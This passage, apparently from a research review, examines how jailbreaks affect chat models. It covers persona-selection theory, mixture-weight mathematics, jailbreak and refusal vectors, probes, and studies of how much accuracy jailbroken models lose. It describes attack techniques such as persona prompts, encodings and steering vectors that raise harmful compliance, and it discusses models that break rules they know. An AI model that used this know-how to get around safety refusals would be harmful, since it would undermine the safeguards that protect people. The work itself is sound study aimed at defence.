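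The theory can explain almost any jailbreak after the fact, because it can say the model is playing another character, playing the Assistant badly, or playing no character. Testing it requires a measurement that could contradict it, and the Assistant Axis is a candidate. If the theory is right, persona prompts should move a model much further along the axis than meaningless strings do, but Lu and colleagues tested only persona prompts.

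Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much the theory leaves out. On what they call the "shoggoth" view, the network has alien goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. On the opposite view, the network is like an operating system that runs characters but has no goals of its own. An intermediate view adds a simple mechanism, learned in post-training, that selects which character speaks. On the operating-system view, a jailbreak could expose only other characters and ordinary text, whereas on the shoggoth view it might expose the network's own plans. Marks and colleagues consider the strong shoggoth view less likely because chat models mostly write like base models outside the chat format.

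One observation by Marks and colleagues doesn't fit a pure selection account either. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of some instructions for making anthrax, as a plain document with no user or assistant turns. The model always changed the subject. If post-training had affected only the character who speaks in the assistant's turns, the model should have continued the document. They suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the model writes. Getting a chat model to stop being the Assistant therefore doesn't always get around its safety training.

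### Selection as a weighted mixture

Wolf and colleagues, in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), make the idea of selection mathematical. They treat a model's output as a mixture of well-behaved and badly behaved components, each with a weight. A prompt shifts weight towards the components that make the prompt most likely. If a bad component starts with weight w, and each of n sentences is k times as likely under it as under the rest of the mixture, its new weight is

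w′ = w · kⁿ / (w · kⁿ + 1 − w)

Suppose a villain has a weight of 0.001 and each sentence multiplies its odds by ten. One sentence raises the weight to about 0.01, two to 0.09, three to 0.5 and four to 0.91. If safety training made the villain a thousand times less likely initially, the attacker would need only three more sentences. An ordinary question that multiplies the assistant's odds by ten cancels one of the villain's sentences, which is roughly what happened to Qwen's information broker.

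The result has limits. A prompt can't raise the weight of a component that starts at exactly zero. If the villain agrees to a certain request only 80 per cent of the time, no number of sentences can raise the model's rate above 80 per cent unless another component has a higher rate. A commenter on the online essay *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* wrote that Wolf and colleagues had proved that a prompt can make any possible behaviour almost certain, but withdrew the claim after rereading the paper. The factor of ten isn't fixed, because developers can train a model on persona prompts so that each sentence shifts it less.

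Another commenter called the proof silly because it seemed to show only that a model can repeat what it could already say. Also, even if a prompt that unlocks a behaviour exists, people may not be able to find it. Every encrypted file has a key that opens it, but the file is safe because finding the key takes too much computation.

The mixture also helps explain how a jailbroken model relates to its base model. In an invented example, post-training has raised the assistant's weight from 10 to 99.8 per cent, and each sentence of the jailbreak multiplies the villain's weight by ten relative to every other character's.

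| Model and prompt | Assistant (%) | Villain (%) | Everyone else (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no jailbreak | 10 | 1 | 89 |
| Base model, three sentences | 0.9 | 91.0 | 8.1 |
| Base model, six sentences | under 0.01 | 99.99 | 0.01 |
| Chat model, no jailbreak | 99.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chat model, three sentences | 49.9 | 50.0 | 0.05 |
| Chat model, six sentences | 0.1 | 99.9 | under 0.01 |

After six sentences, the two models are almost indistinguishable, but neither behaves like the base model without the jailbreak, which assigns most of its probability to other characters. The models are similar because the prompt specifies the same character for both, and its effect outweighs the difference between them. A persona jailbreak can therefore make a chat model resemble its base model under the same prompt without undoing any post-training, so the resemblance doesn't show that the jailbreak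 has brought back the base model.

Chat models that play villains seem to keep some of the assistant's habits. When Lu and colleagues had Qwen play a hacker, it gave its advice as a tidy list in which each item had a label and an explanation. Gemma did much the same when it played a student who cheats in exams. Both models expressed the character's opinions in the assistant's format. Giving a base model the same persona prompts would show how much of this behavior comes from post-training.

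### What jailbreaks say about a model's values

Some critics take jailbreaks as proof that developers haven't managed to give models human values. They argue that text alone can make any current chat model act against the values its developers intended, which couldn't happen if the model had internalised those values. They conclude that models, however well they understand these values, haven't internalised them and at most have a weak preference for acting on them.

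*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* argues that models have learned narrow stand-ins for the rule against helping people cause serious harm. The essay considers only flagrant requests, such as one for a nerve agent recipe. Models can identify such help as wrong, nobody rewarded them for giving it, and AI companies have every reason to stop it. Yet changing the language, tense or encoding of the request has repeatedly got models to comply. The essay takes this as evidence of inner misalignment, meaning that a model trained to behave well has learned some other objective, which matches the intended one only under conditions like those in training. It also takes it as evidence against "alignment by default", the hope that capable models will readily absorb ordinary human values from their training data.

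Kabir and Tiganj's results support one step of this argument, because their reward-trained models carried out requests while still rating them as ones an assistant should refuse. According to the essay, some would call the problem a lack of robustness instead of misalignment, but that description fits badly with a model that seems to know the rule and breaks it anyway.

A commenter objected that the argument treats a language model as a single agent. On the persona view, values belong to characters. A persona jailbreak makes the model speak as another character without changing the Assistant's values, so whether the model is aligned depends on which character is speaking. In jailbreaks that tell a sad or urgent story, the commenter argued, the Assistant is still speaking but has been deceived, and its decision might be right if the story were true.

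The first of these defences has some experimental support. Qwen began to refuse again once ordinary questions had brought it back to its usual range, as one would expect if the Assistant had kept its values while another character spoke. But the defence probably doesn't apply to every attack. When a model answers a request because the user put it in the past tense, no new character has appeared and the user hasn't lied to it. Such attacks better support the essay's claim that the model learned too narrow a rule. Translation is a harder case, since Yoo and colleagues' results suggest that changing the language may also shift the model's character.

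The essay's author replied that the safety of the whole system is what matters, and divided alignment by default into two claims. One is that developers can easily train a well-behaved character. The other is that they can easily make it dominant, so that it stays in charge even when users try to dislodge it. The author considers jailbreaks strong evidence against dominance but only weak evidence against the idea that developers can train a good character. The commenter agreed about dominance.

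That division seems right, and it exposes a weakness in the critics' argument. If a value counts as internalised only when no text can dislodge it, then in Wolf and colleagues' account a model would have to give every bad character a weight of exactly zero. People wouldn't meet a comparable standard either, since confidence tricks and emotional blackmail work on them. How much effort it takes to dislodge the Assistant is a more useful measure. For the three open models that Lu and colleagues tested, a single persona prompt was usually enough.

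## Whether different jailbreaks lead to the same internal state

If jailbreaks as different as a role-playing prompt, a meaningless string and a request hidden in program code all restored the base model, they should put a chat model's activations in a similar state, close to the base model's on the same text. Neither result alone would show that the base model had been restored, because the attacks could all produce the same careless assistant, and a chat model may be close to its base model before any attack. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), fine-tuned copies of a model still had activations extremely similar to the original's on web text after 800 training steps.

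### Jailbreak vectors

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, a paper first released in 2024, looked for something that different attacks have in common. They used 352 harmful requests, 26 kinds of jailbreak and seven chat models, but no base models. For each effective kind of jailbreak j, they recorded a middle layer's activations at the end of each request, with and without the attack, and averaged the differences:

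v_j = mean of (activation with jailbreak j − activation without it)

They then subtracted this "jailbreak vector" at every token while a model answered prompts that had previously jailbroken it, most of which used other attacks. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same length. The table shows the percentage of those attacks that still worked on five of the models. The third column uses jailbreak vectors from which Ball and colleagues had removed a "harmfulness direction".

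| Chat model | Jailbreak vectors | Without the harmfulness direction | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3 | 48.0 | 66.2 |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1 | 29.6 | 61.3 |
| MPT 7B | 4.5 | 6.6 | 71.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 58.3 | 80.3 |

Subtracting the vector derived from meaningless strings stopped every attack tested on the Vicuna and Qwen models, including role-playing ones. Adding jailbreak vectors instead made the models comply with harmful requests. Subtraction had side effects, including a drop of 16 percentage points in Qwen's score on a general knowledge test, but most of the blocked attacks ended in a clear refusal.

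Ball and colleagues conclude that the attacks share a mechanism. Their results are good evidence that the attacks all move a model away from the state in which it refuses, but much weaker evidence that they move it to the same state. Subtracting any jailbreak vector pushes the activations back towards those for a plain harmful request, which could restore refusals whatever state the attack had produced.

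The vectors' similarity to each other is also weaker evidence of a shared internal state than it looks. Their average cosine similarity was between 0.49 and 0.66, depending on the model. But every vector starts from the same point, the activations on plain requests. If that point and the end points of two attacks were unrelated and equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle, so the two vectors would meet at 60 degrees and have a cosine similarity of 0.5. One control partly weakens this objection. Translating requests into Italian, which failed as a jailbreak, gave a vector with the same starting point but markedly less similarity to the others.

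In the 2024 version, Ball and colleagues also plotted the change in activations for each prompt. The changes clustered by type of attack. This was true even for the meaningless strings, though they were different for every request. So the attacks had an effect in common, but each type also had an effect of its own.

### Losing sight of harm, or losing the refusal

Ball and colleagues found the harmfulness direction by having ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one in nearly the same words, then averaging the difference in activations. In most of the models, every effective jailbreak weakened the signal along this direction at the end of the request. Removing the direction from the jailbreak vectors also made them much less effective at stopping attacks, except in MPT 7B. A weaker harmfulness signal therefore seems to explain much of the common effect, but not all of it, because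 the remaining vectors still stopped more attacks than random ones. The attacks that weakened the signal most also didn't succeed most often.

The signal may partly reflect refusal, though. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that activations at the last token of the user's own words clustered by whether the request was harmful, even if the model went on to comply. They clustered by whether the model would refuse at the last token of the full prompt, which comes after the formatting that ends the user's turn. Ball and colleagues took their main measurements at the end-of-instruction marker, so they probably picked up a good deal of the refusal signal. When they averaged over all the tokens instead, most models showed a smaller drop.

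Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured harmfulness and refusal separately for three successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Before the answer began, the attacks had quite different effects:

| Attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | Present | Suppressed |
| Automatic rewording of the request | Suppressed | Present |
| Request hidden in code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

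The rewording result is odd because the model complied even though its refusal signal was active. It also conflicts with the researchers' own summary that successful attacks suppress refusal while the model reads the prompt.

During the answer, the persona and rewording attacks came to produce similarly strong signals in both directions, while the code attack still produced weaker ones. This is the best evidence that different jailbreaks can lead to a similar state, but by then the model was processing its own harmful answers, and similar text would produce similar signals anyway. The comparison also covers only two directions out of thousands, and none of the models was a base model.

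Forced openings seem to work in yet another way. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), adding the harmfulness direction back during such an attack did not selectively restore refusals at any of four layers or three strengths. Other interventions did work, including one that inserted an internal state associated with refusing. They raised refusals from at most 4 per cent to between 24 and 78 per cent. A model under this attack may already represent the request as harmful.

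### Probes and unfamiliar attacks

If successful jailbreaks shared the same internal pattern, a probe trained on some attacks should be able to predict whether others succeed. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024), using 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 35 methods. Their probes used a model's activations at the end of the prompt to predict whether the attempt would succeed.

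An earlier workshop version covered only the chat model Gemma 7B. In it, Kirch and colleagues reported 93 per cent accuracy for a linear probe and 87 per cent for a small neural network. When they left one jailbreak method out of training and tested the probes on it, average accuracy fell to 64 and 59 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For some methods, the probes did worse than guessing.

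The later version covers five chat models. The probes' accuracy on familiar attacks was above 80 per cent in three of them and at least 70 per cent in the other two. On unfamiliar attacks it was typically below 70 per cent, but the probes transferred much better on Ministral 8B, which Kirch and colleagues describe as lacking safety training.

Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt. Part of the drop in the probes' accuracy on unfamiliar attacks may have a simpler cause. On Gemma, the best method succeeded 83 per cent of the time and the median method 4 per cent, so a probe could score well on familiar attacks just by recognising the method. That wouldn't help with an unfamiliar method, because the test examples all used that method and were split evenly between successes and failures. They also acknowledge that a universal feature may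 exist that their probes are too simple to find.

The probes did detect something that affects behaviour. Using the neural-network probe to guide changes to Gemma's activations raised harmful compliance from 17 to 74 per cent.

These results are compatible with the jailbreak vector findings. Ball and colleagues compared prompts with and without an attack, while Kirch and colleagues compared successful attacks with failed ones. Attacks could all weaken the same refusal response, yet succeed or fail for reasons specific to each method.

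The effect of an attack also depends on the model. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) applied nine kinds of attack to newer models and examined cases where the most likely opening of the answer became high-risk. In Gemma 4, 75.6 per cent of these openings were not among the model's likely candidates before the attack. In Qwen 3.8, 56.7 per cent were already likely candidates but became risky only in the context of the attack. The study measured outputs rather than activations, but its results make a single mechanism for compliance seem less likely.

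### More than one refusal direction

Attacks could also lead to different states because there are several ways to switch off refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found whole regions of directions that control refusal, with up to five independent dimensions in every model tested.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, extracted a direction for each of 11 kinds of non-compliance, such as refusing to help with crimes, asking for missing information or admitting that a task is impossible. The cosine similarities between these directions were mostly 0.4 to 0.6. Most of the directions start from the same set of harmless prompts, so the triangle argument applies here too, and they may have less in common than they appear to.

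In practice, though, the directions were nearly interchangeable. Adding any of them made the three chat models refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often, and refusal rates were similar whichever direction was added. The choice of direction mainly affected how the models refused, for example whether they cited a policy or asked for more context.

Removing the directions had less uniform effects. Without the safety direction, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests, but they still declined roughly 30 to 50 per cent of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities. This is consistent with Kabir and Tiganj's finding that their abliterated Llama complied with harmful requests but still usually answered that invented things don't exist.

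Two jailbreaks could therefore suppress different parts of the refusal mechanism and still produce the same compliance, so differences between their activations are consistent with the subtraction account.

### What pictures of activations can show

Much of the evidence about where jailbreaks lead comes from plots that squeeze thousands of dimensions into two or three. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, plotted seven families of jailbreak prompts for Llama 3.1 8B. The families occupied different regions, and some overlapped with harmless prompts, including harmless ones that sound dangerous. The researchers themselves caution that the plots can't settle whether the attacks share a safety direction in the full space. (Their "Base" results are for the model without their defence, not for a pretrained model.)

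The plots show only the first three principal components. Dropping the other dimensions can bring points closer together but never push them further apart, so the separation between the families is real. Their overlap with harmless prompts could be an artefact, because the plots may omit the dimensions that distinguish the families from those prompts.

Another common method, t-SNE, is worse for judging distance. It is designed to keep each point's nearest neighbours nearby, even if that means stretching or shrinking larger distances, so clusters that are far apart on the plot may be close together in the model. In the workshop version of their paper, Kirch and colleagues used t-SNE to show that attacks cluster by method. The plot supports that claim, but it can't show how far apart the methods are, or whether any of them is near a base model.

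Small samples add to the confusion. An earlier analysis with 100 prompts of each type found most jailbreak prompts among the harmless ones. When Gao, Geng and colleagues (2024) repeated it in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* with 5,000 harmless and 5,000 harmful prompts, about half of the jailbreaks lined up with the harmful prompts instead. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) interprets its plots as showing nearly the opposite of the earlier analysis, with successful jailbreaks moving into the harmful region as they pass through the network.

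In their full analysis of 32,507 prompts on Vicuna 7B, Gao and colleagues found that the activations from seven kinds of jailbreak mostly fell outside the region occupied by ordinary harmful requests. They then shifted the activations of harmful requests in random directions. The model resisted more than 99 per cent of these requests before the shift, and fewer as the shifts grew larger. If a large enough shift in almost any direction weakens refusal, successful jailbreaks don't need to lead to the same internal state. That would fit the impairment account better than the reversion account.

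### Recognising a prompt and identifying a state

In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) trained classifiers to tell jailbreak prompts from harmless ones using the activations of eight models. These included the base and chat versions of GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, as well as an abliterated Llama. The classifiers worked well on all eight, often using activations from early layers.

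Since this works in base models, which have had no safety training, the classifiers must be detecting something about the text. Jailbreak prompts often differ from ordinary questions by including elaborate role-play or orders to ignore rules. The classifiers were also trained on labels for the prompts, not on whether the attacks succeeded. A similar detector in *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) became less accurate when the harmless examples were close to the safety boundary, such as a request to write an email asking someone for their login details.

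The same point weakens the original test. A base model's activations also differ between a role-playing prompt and a piece of code, so different jailbreaks would produce different activations in a chat model even if each had completely restored the base model. Separate regions for different attacks therefore don't rule out reversion. The decisive test is to compare the jailbroken chat model's activations with the base model's on the same prompt.

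No published study appears to have made that comparison for jailbreak prompts. Kadali and Papalexakis had suitable models and gave them the same prompts, but analysed each model separately. They write that abliterated models "behave more like base models", but they didn't measure the distance between the two kinds of model.

Some indirect evidence suggests that pretraining affects which jailbreaks work on a model. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave 75 small base models the same safety training, twice each with different random seeds, and recorded how often each jailbreak prompt got past the resulting chat models' refusals. These rates had a correlation of 0.984 between two chat models made from the same base model, and 0.811 between chat models whose base models differed only in the random seed used in pretraining.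 A chat model's weaknesses therefore clearly depend partly on its particular base model. But a jailbreak can exploit a weakness inherited from the base model without making the answer any more like the base model's.

Measuring the distance directly would be fairly easy for open models. For each prompt x, researchers could compute

gap(x) = ‖h_chat(x) − h_base(x)‖

where h is a model's activation at a chosen layer and token. They could then compare successful and failed attempts by the same method, so that the style of the prompt doesn't decide the result. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) offers another measure, which counts how many of a prompt's 100 nearest neighbours are the same in both models. If jailbreaks restore the base model, the gap should shrink and the shared neighbours increase when an attack succeeds. If they only remove refusals, most of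 the change should lie along the refusal directions, and the rest of the gap should stay about the same.

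## What jailbroken models know and how well they perform

When a chat model refuses to give a figure and then gives one under a jailbreak, the base model may have already encoded that figure, or the chat model may have made it up to satisfy the prompt. Some researchers have tested this by trying to predict jailbroken answers from the base model. Other experiments use questions with known answers to check whether a jailbreak restores a model's full ability or only its willingness to reply.

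### Predicting refused answers from the base model

In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) asked three small chat models (Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 2 2B and Yi 6B) for numbers that chat models often decline to give. The numbers included the average IQ of a country's people, the divorce rate in an occupation and the share of a politician's statements that are lies. The questions covered 222 countries, 939 occupations, 2,282 political leaders and 1,000 invented names. Many of these quantities have no reliable true value, and the researchers weren't checking accuracy. The models refused 63 per cent of the time on average. Two jailbreaks, one using five sample answers and the other using role-play, got the models to give numbers.

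The researchers then gave each model a neutral sentence saying only that a document describes, for example, dentists. They recorded the activations h at the last token and fitted a linear probe with weights w and a constant b:

predicted answer = w · h(dentists) + b

Fitting sets w and b to bring the predictions close to the numbers the jailbroken model gave. The neutral sentence contains neither the question nor the jailbreak, so if the probe also works on occupations left out of the fitting, the model's ordinary representation of an occupation must already contain something close to the refused answer. For Gemma 2 9B, most correlations between predictions and jailbroken answers were around 0.7, and some exceeded 0.9. Correlations were lower for the two smaller models, but many were still around 0.6.

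To compare chat models with their base models, Shrivastava and Holtzman trained a second set of probes using only the base models' activations and answers to the plain questions. (They assume that base models don't refuse, although the base version of Gemma 2 9B does refuse some harmful requests.) They applied these probes to the chat models' activations and compared the predictions with the chat models' jailbroken answers. On many attributes, the base-trained probes did about as well as probes trained on the chat models. They transferred best on countries, and also transferred on many of the questions about occupations. They did much worse on political leaders and invented names, often on attributes where the chat model's own probe had also failed.

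The failure on invented names is reassuring, because an imaginary person has no net worth to know. The failure on leaders is harder to explain, but perhaps models this small know little about most of the people who have governed 177 countries since 1989.

Two separately pretrained language models would probably agree on which countries are poor, but they would encode it in unrelated patterns of activations, so a probe fitted to one should be useless on the other. The successful transfers are good evidence that the chat models inherited the base models' encoding. They are weaker evidence that the two models give the same answers, because correlation ignores the absolute size of the answers. If the base model's answers for three occupations were 10, 20 and 30 and the jailbroken model's were 40, 50 and 60, the correlation would be 1. The researchers also reported the best layer for each attribute,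 which inflates the results a little. Gemma 2 9B never refused to give a country's population or an occupation's yearly income, so some of the information wasn't secret.

These results don't distinguish reversion from subtraction. The activations came from chat models processing a harmless sentence without a jailbreak, so the information was already in the models and the jailbreak didn't have to restore it.

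Du and colleagues found similar continuity for plain facts. They ran a model on a true statement, such as "Paris is in France", and on a matching false one, such as "Seattle is in France". Then they copied activations from the first run into the second, one layer and one token at a time. If a copy shifted the model's output from "false" towards "true", that location held some information about the fact. For Llama 3.1 8B, the resulting maps for the base and chat versions correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets, although the method rounds weaker effects down to zero, which may make the maps look more alike.

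Du and colleagues also copied activations between the two versions. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the chat model, but those from the chat model often failed in the base model. Post-training apparently left the old representations usable and added new ones that the base model can't use. A jailbroken chat model could therefore draw on knowledge in a form its base model doesn't have.

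### Answers made up for the prompt

If a model stores a refused number along with the occupation, a probe should do about as well on the neutral sentence as on the jailbreak prompt. Shrivastava and Holtzman found that correlations were more than 0.1 higher in nearly every case with the prompt built from sample answers than with the neutral sentence. With the role-playing prompt, the change ranged from a drop of 0.3 to a gain of 0.9. They suggest that the models may be confabulating, or making up an answer in response to the particular jailbreak. Yet in their discussion they call the improvement surprisingly small and conclude that jailbreaks do bring out a model's latent "beliefs".

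The improvement is weak evidence that the model invents its answers. A model that has just read the question has probably begun to compute its answer, so a probe should do better at that point even if the answer comes from stored knowledge. Checking whether the two jailbreaks produce the same number for the same occupation would be more informative.

Another experiment supports the idea of stored knowledge, at least for some attributes. The researchers had jailbroken models compare up to 15,000 pairs of countries, occupations or leaders, for example by asking which of two countries has more income inequality, and used the answers to rank them. The rankings of occupations by average IQ and by share of women correlated at over 0.7 with the values the probes had predicted. If the models had invented each number on the spot, their comparisons would be unlikely to follow the same order.

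Some jailbroken answers are certainly invented, though. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024) concluded that many apparent jailbreaks are hallucinations, in which a model complies but its answer is wrong or wouldn't work. Kabir and Tiganj's reward-trained models also made things up. These inventions aren't evidence for any one account of jailbreaks, because both a base model continuing a document and an assistant that has lost the ability to decline will produce plausible falsehoods.

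### Skills that survive fine-tuning

An older experiment shows how a pretrained skill can survive training that seems to remove it. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) pretrained small transformers on tasks such as counting how often a given letter occurs in a string. For some models, the letter to count was almost always *a*. The researchers then fine-tuned these models to count *b*, using strings that always contained one more *b* than *a*, so a model could solve the new task by counting *a* as before and adding one.

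The models seem to have kept the original skill and learned a small added step around it, which Jain and colleagues call a "wrapper." They stopped giving the number of *a*'s, but a linear probe could still recover it from their activations. After gentle fine-tuning, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the old answers and lowered performance on the new task.

This is a small-scale example of reversion, since the old behaviour returned as the new one disappeared. Abliteration is a similarly narrow edit, but it leaves most of the assistant's behaviour intact, presumably because refusal, layout and instruction following don't all depend on the same few components after post-training, so one edit can't remove them all.

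The researchers repeated the test on models that write short children's stories. They pretrained the models on stories that included plot twists, fine-tuned them to avoid twists, then trained them to write twists again. As a control, they gave the same final training to a model whose pretraining stories had no twists. Some of the fine-tuned models had never really stopped writing twists, so the fairest comparison is between the control and the two models that had fallen to its starting level.

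| Steps of retraining | Stories with twists, two fine-tuned models (%) | Control (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 and 12 | 12 |
| 30 | 44 and 56 | 31 |
| 300 | 69 and 81 | 44 |
| 3,000 | 75 and 81 | 81 |

The two models relearned the skill faster than the control learned it, so the skill had survived, but the control eventually caught up. Ji and colleagues' rebound experiments had no such control.

These models were tiny and only briefly fine-tuned. Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate sometimes damaged the old counting skill as well. Commercial models go through far longer and more varied post-training, so "thin wrapper" may be a poor description of its effect.

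### The jailbreak tax

Surviving knowledge is of little use to an attacker if the jailbroken model can't apply it. Testing whether it can is difficult because judging a harmful answer takes expertise, and there is usually no record of how well the model would have answered without its refusals. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems in *The Jailbreak Tax* by teaching models to refuse harmless questions with known answers.

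They started with finished chat models and measured their accuracy on school mathematics, competition mathematics and multiple-choice biology. Then they made the Llama 3.1 models refuse one of these subjects, either through a standing instruction in the system prompt or through fine-tuning on sample refusals. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on the refusals it already had, and reworded sums so that they were about bombs or drug trafficking. Finally, they jailbroke the models and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

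tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

Jailbroken accuracy counts only the questions the model answered, so a jailbreak isn't penalised for often failing to get an answer. A jailbreak tax of zero means that the attack restored all the ability that refusals had blocked.

This experiment tests restoration directly because the model existed in the earlier state and its score in that state is known. In most jailbreak studies, the "restored" model is hypothetical. However, the earlier state here is a chat model without one particular refusal, so the experiment tests whether a jailbreak removes that refusal. Nikolić and colleagues call this chat model the "base" model, but it had been through post-training.

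The eight jailbreaks differed widely in how much they reduced accuracy. Countermanding the system prompt did not reduce it, and retraining the model or filling the prompt with examples of compliance reduced it only a little. The most damaging attacks used a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly until the target complied. The highest tax, or share of accuracy lost, was 92 per cent. Llama 3.1 70B began at 93.9 per cent on school mathematics, and a tax of that size would leave a model that started there with less than 8 per cent. Claude 3.5 Haiku lost up to 26 per cent on the reworded sums, even though the rewriting attacks got answers from it more than 99 per cent of the time. Across attacks, success in getting an answer did little to predict whether the answer would be right.

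Some attacks barely reduce performance, so making the models refuse can't have destroyed their ability to answer. Nikolić and colleagues also tested two of the altered models on subjects they were still allowed to answer and found no significant loss, so the damage must come from the attacks. In one example, a jailbroken model doing a pay calculation split 20 shipments between two pay rates for no reason and answered 7 instead of 20. That looks like an assistant making a mistake, as the impairment account predicts.

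Some of the tax may come from lost information rather than lost ability. A second model that keeps rewriting a question can drop a number or change the meaning, and the target then correctly answers a different question. The researchers told the rewriting models to leave the question unchanged, but models don't always follow such instructions. The comparison also has a selection problem, because the original accuracy is measured on every question and the jailbroken accuracy only on those the target answered under attack. For one model, prompts full of examples succeeded on fewer than 20 per cent of the biology questions, and those questions may have been easier or harder than the rest.

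Jailbreaking reduced accuracy about as much in Llama 3.1 405B as in the versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The loss wasn't consistently larger on harder problems, and the rewriting attacks lowered accuracy most on school mathematics.

### Stronger Claude models lose less

A year later, a group at Anthropic got a different result on model size. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., May 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Nineteen of the jailbreaks encoded the question, and the other nine used role-play, injected instructions, meaningless strings and similar devices. Many came from people paid to attack Anthropic's safeguards. The researchers tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

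All five benchmarks were multiple-choice, and most dealt with biology. The table shows accuracy without a jailbreak and average accuracy across the 28 jailbreaks, for the weakest model and for Opus 4.6 with maximum written reasoning.

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5, plain (%) | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken (%) | Opus 4.6, plain (%) | Opus 4.6, jailbroken (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64.6 | 39.1 | 92.4 | 87.3 |
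| Biosecurity knowledge (WMDP Bio) | 82.2 | 55.1 | 89.9 | 87.8 |
| Virology (VCT) | 47.9 | 32.7 | 71.9 | 67.4 |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 53.7 | 37.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Gene cloning (CloningScenarios) | 57.6 | 39.7 | 97.0 | 73.2 |

Haiku lost an average of 33.1 per cent of its accuracy and Opus 7.7 per cent. The losses for the models in between ranged from about 24 per cent for Sonnet 4 down to about 11 per cent for Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning. Most of the strongest model's loss was on gene cloning, where its almost perfect score fell by nearly a quarter. Those questions contain long protocols that have to be encoded, so the median jailbreak added almost 16,000 tokens to the prompt, compared with about 2,200 or fewer on the other benchmarks.

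How much accuracy the models lost depended heavily on the kind of jailbreak. Attacks that didn't use a code mostly lowered accuracy by single-digit percentages in every model stronger than Haiku, and meaningless strings had almost no effect even on Haiku. Familiar codes such as Morse didn't hinder the stronger models. A few elaborate codes remained hard for every model, and even the three strongest lost roughly a third of their accuracy with one that hides letters in number sequences. An automated attack designed to get past Anthropic's separate safety classifier lowered Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2 per cent. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the model can ignore the added text and answer the unchanged question.

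Much of the loss of accuracy from codes seems to come from models failing to decode them. In transcripts the researchers read from three of the models, decoding success correlated with accuracy at 0.79, and Opus 4.5 could decode several messages that Haiku couldn't. Reasoning also suffers. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 21.8 per cent on graduate-level science, where working through the problem normally adds 25 points, and 12.0 per cent on biosecurity knowledge, where it adds only one. The researchers treat this pattern as suggestive because they used just five benchmarks. They also cite work by Guo and colleagues in which models could translate a code accurately but struggled to reason while writing in it.

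These results don't really contradict the ones from Llama. The largest losses in the Llama study came from repeatedly rewriting the question, which can remove information that no model could recover. The Claude study used fixed templates that keep the whole question, in code or in plain text, so a stronger model has a better chance of understanding the question. The two studies also define "jailbroken" differently. Nikolić and colleagues' models refused the questions before they were jailbroken, while the Claude models would have answered theirs anyway. The Claude study therefore measured how much a jailbreak prompt distracts a willing model. Zhu and colleagues assume that the results carry over to harmful questions.

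### What post-training contributes to a jailbroken answer

Neither study tested a pretrained model, and Anthropic hasn't released any of Claude's. The answers are still evidence about whether jailbroken models revert to base-model behaviour, because doing well required behaviour that post-training instils or strengthens. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, a response to a school mathematics problem counted as a success only if it set out its reasoning and ended with the result in a prescribed form. The Claude models had to decode a message, work on the problem and then give a letter between two tags, sometimes over two turns. A base model without examples to copy might do some of this, but it might also write another question. Its score could also depend heavily on the prompt format, as base models' scores did in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

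The effect of extended reasoning in Opus 4.6 is stronger evidence. Developers typically use rewards to train models to reason at length after pretraining. At the maximum reasoning setting, the average jailbroken score on graduate-level science rose from 70.9 to 87.3 per cent, a bigger gain than the rise from 85.9 to 92.4 without jailbreaks. On gene cloning, the jailbroken score rose by 10.5 points. A skill that comes largely from post-training shouldn't have helped so much if the jailbreaks had returned Opus to its base model.

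Recall questions are far less useful for telling whether a jailbroken model has reverted to its base model's behavior. A base model shown a few worked examples could probably do well on multiple-choice biosecurity questions, so a jailbroken model that scores well on them could still have reverted. Low scores could mean either reversion or damage, and the kinds of error would help to distinguish the two. Meta has published the pretrained versions of all three Llamas that Nikolić and colleagues used, so anyone could give those models the same math questions and check whether they make the same kinds of errors on the same questions as the jailbroken chat models.

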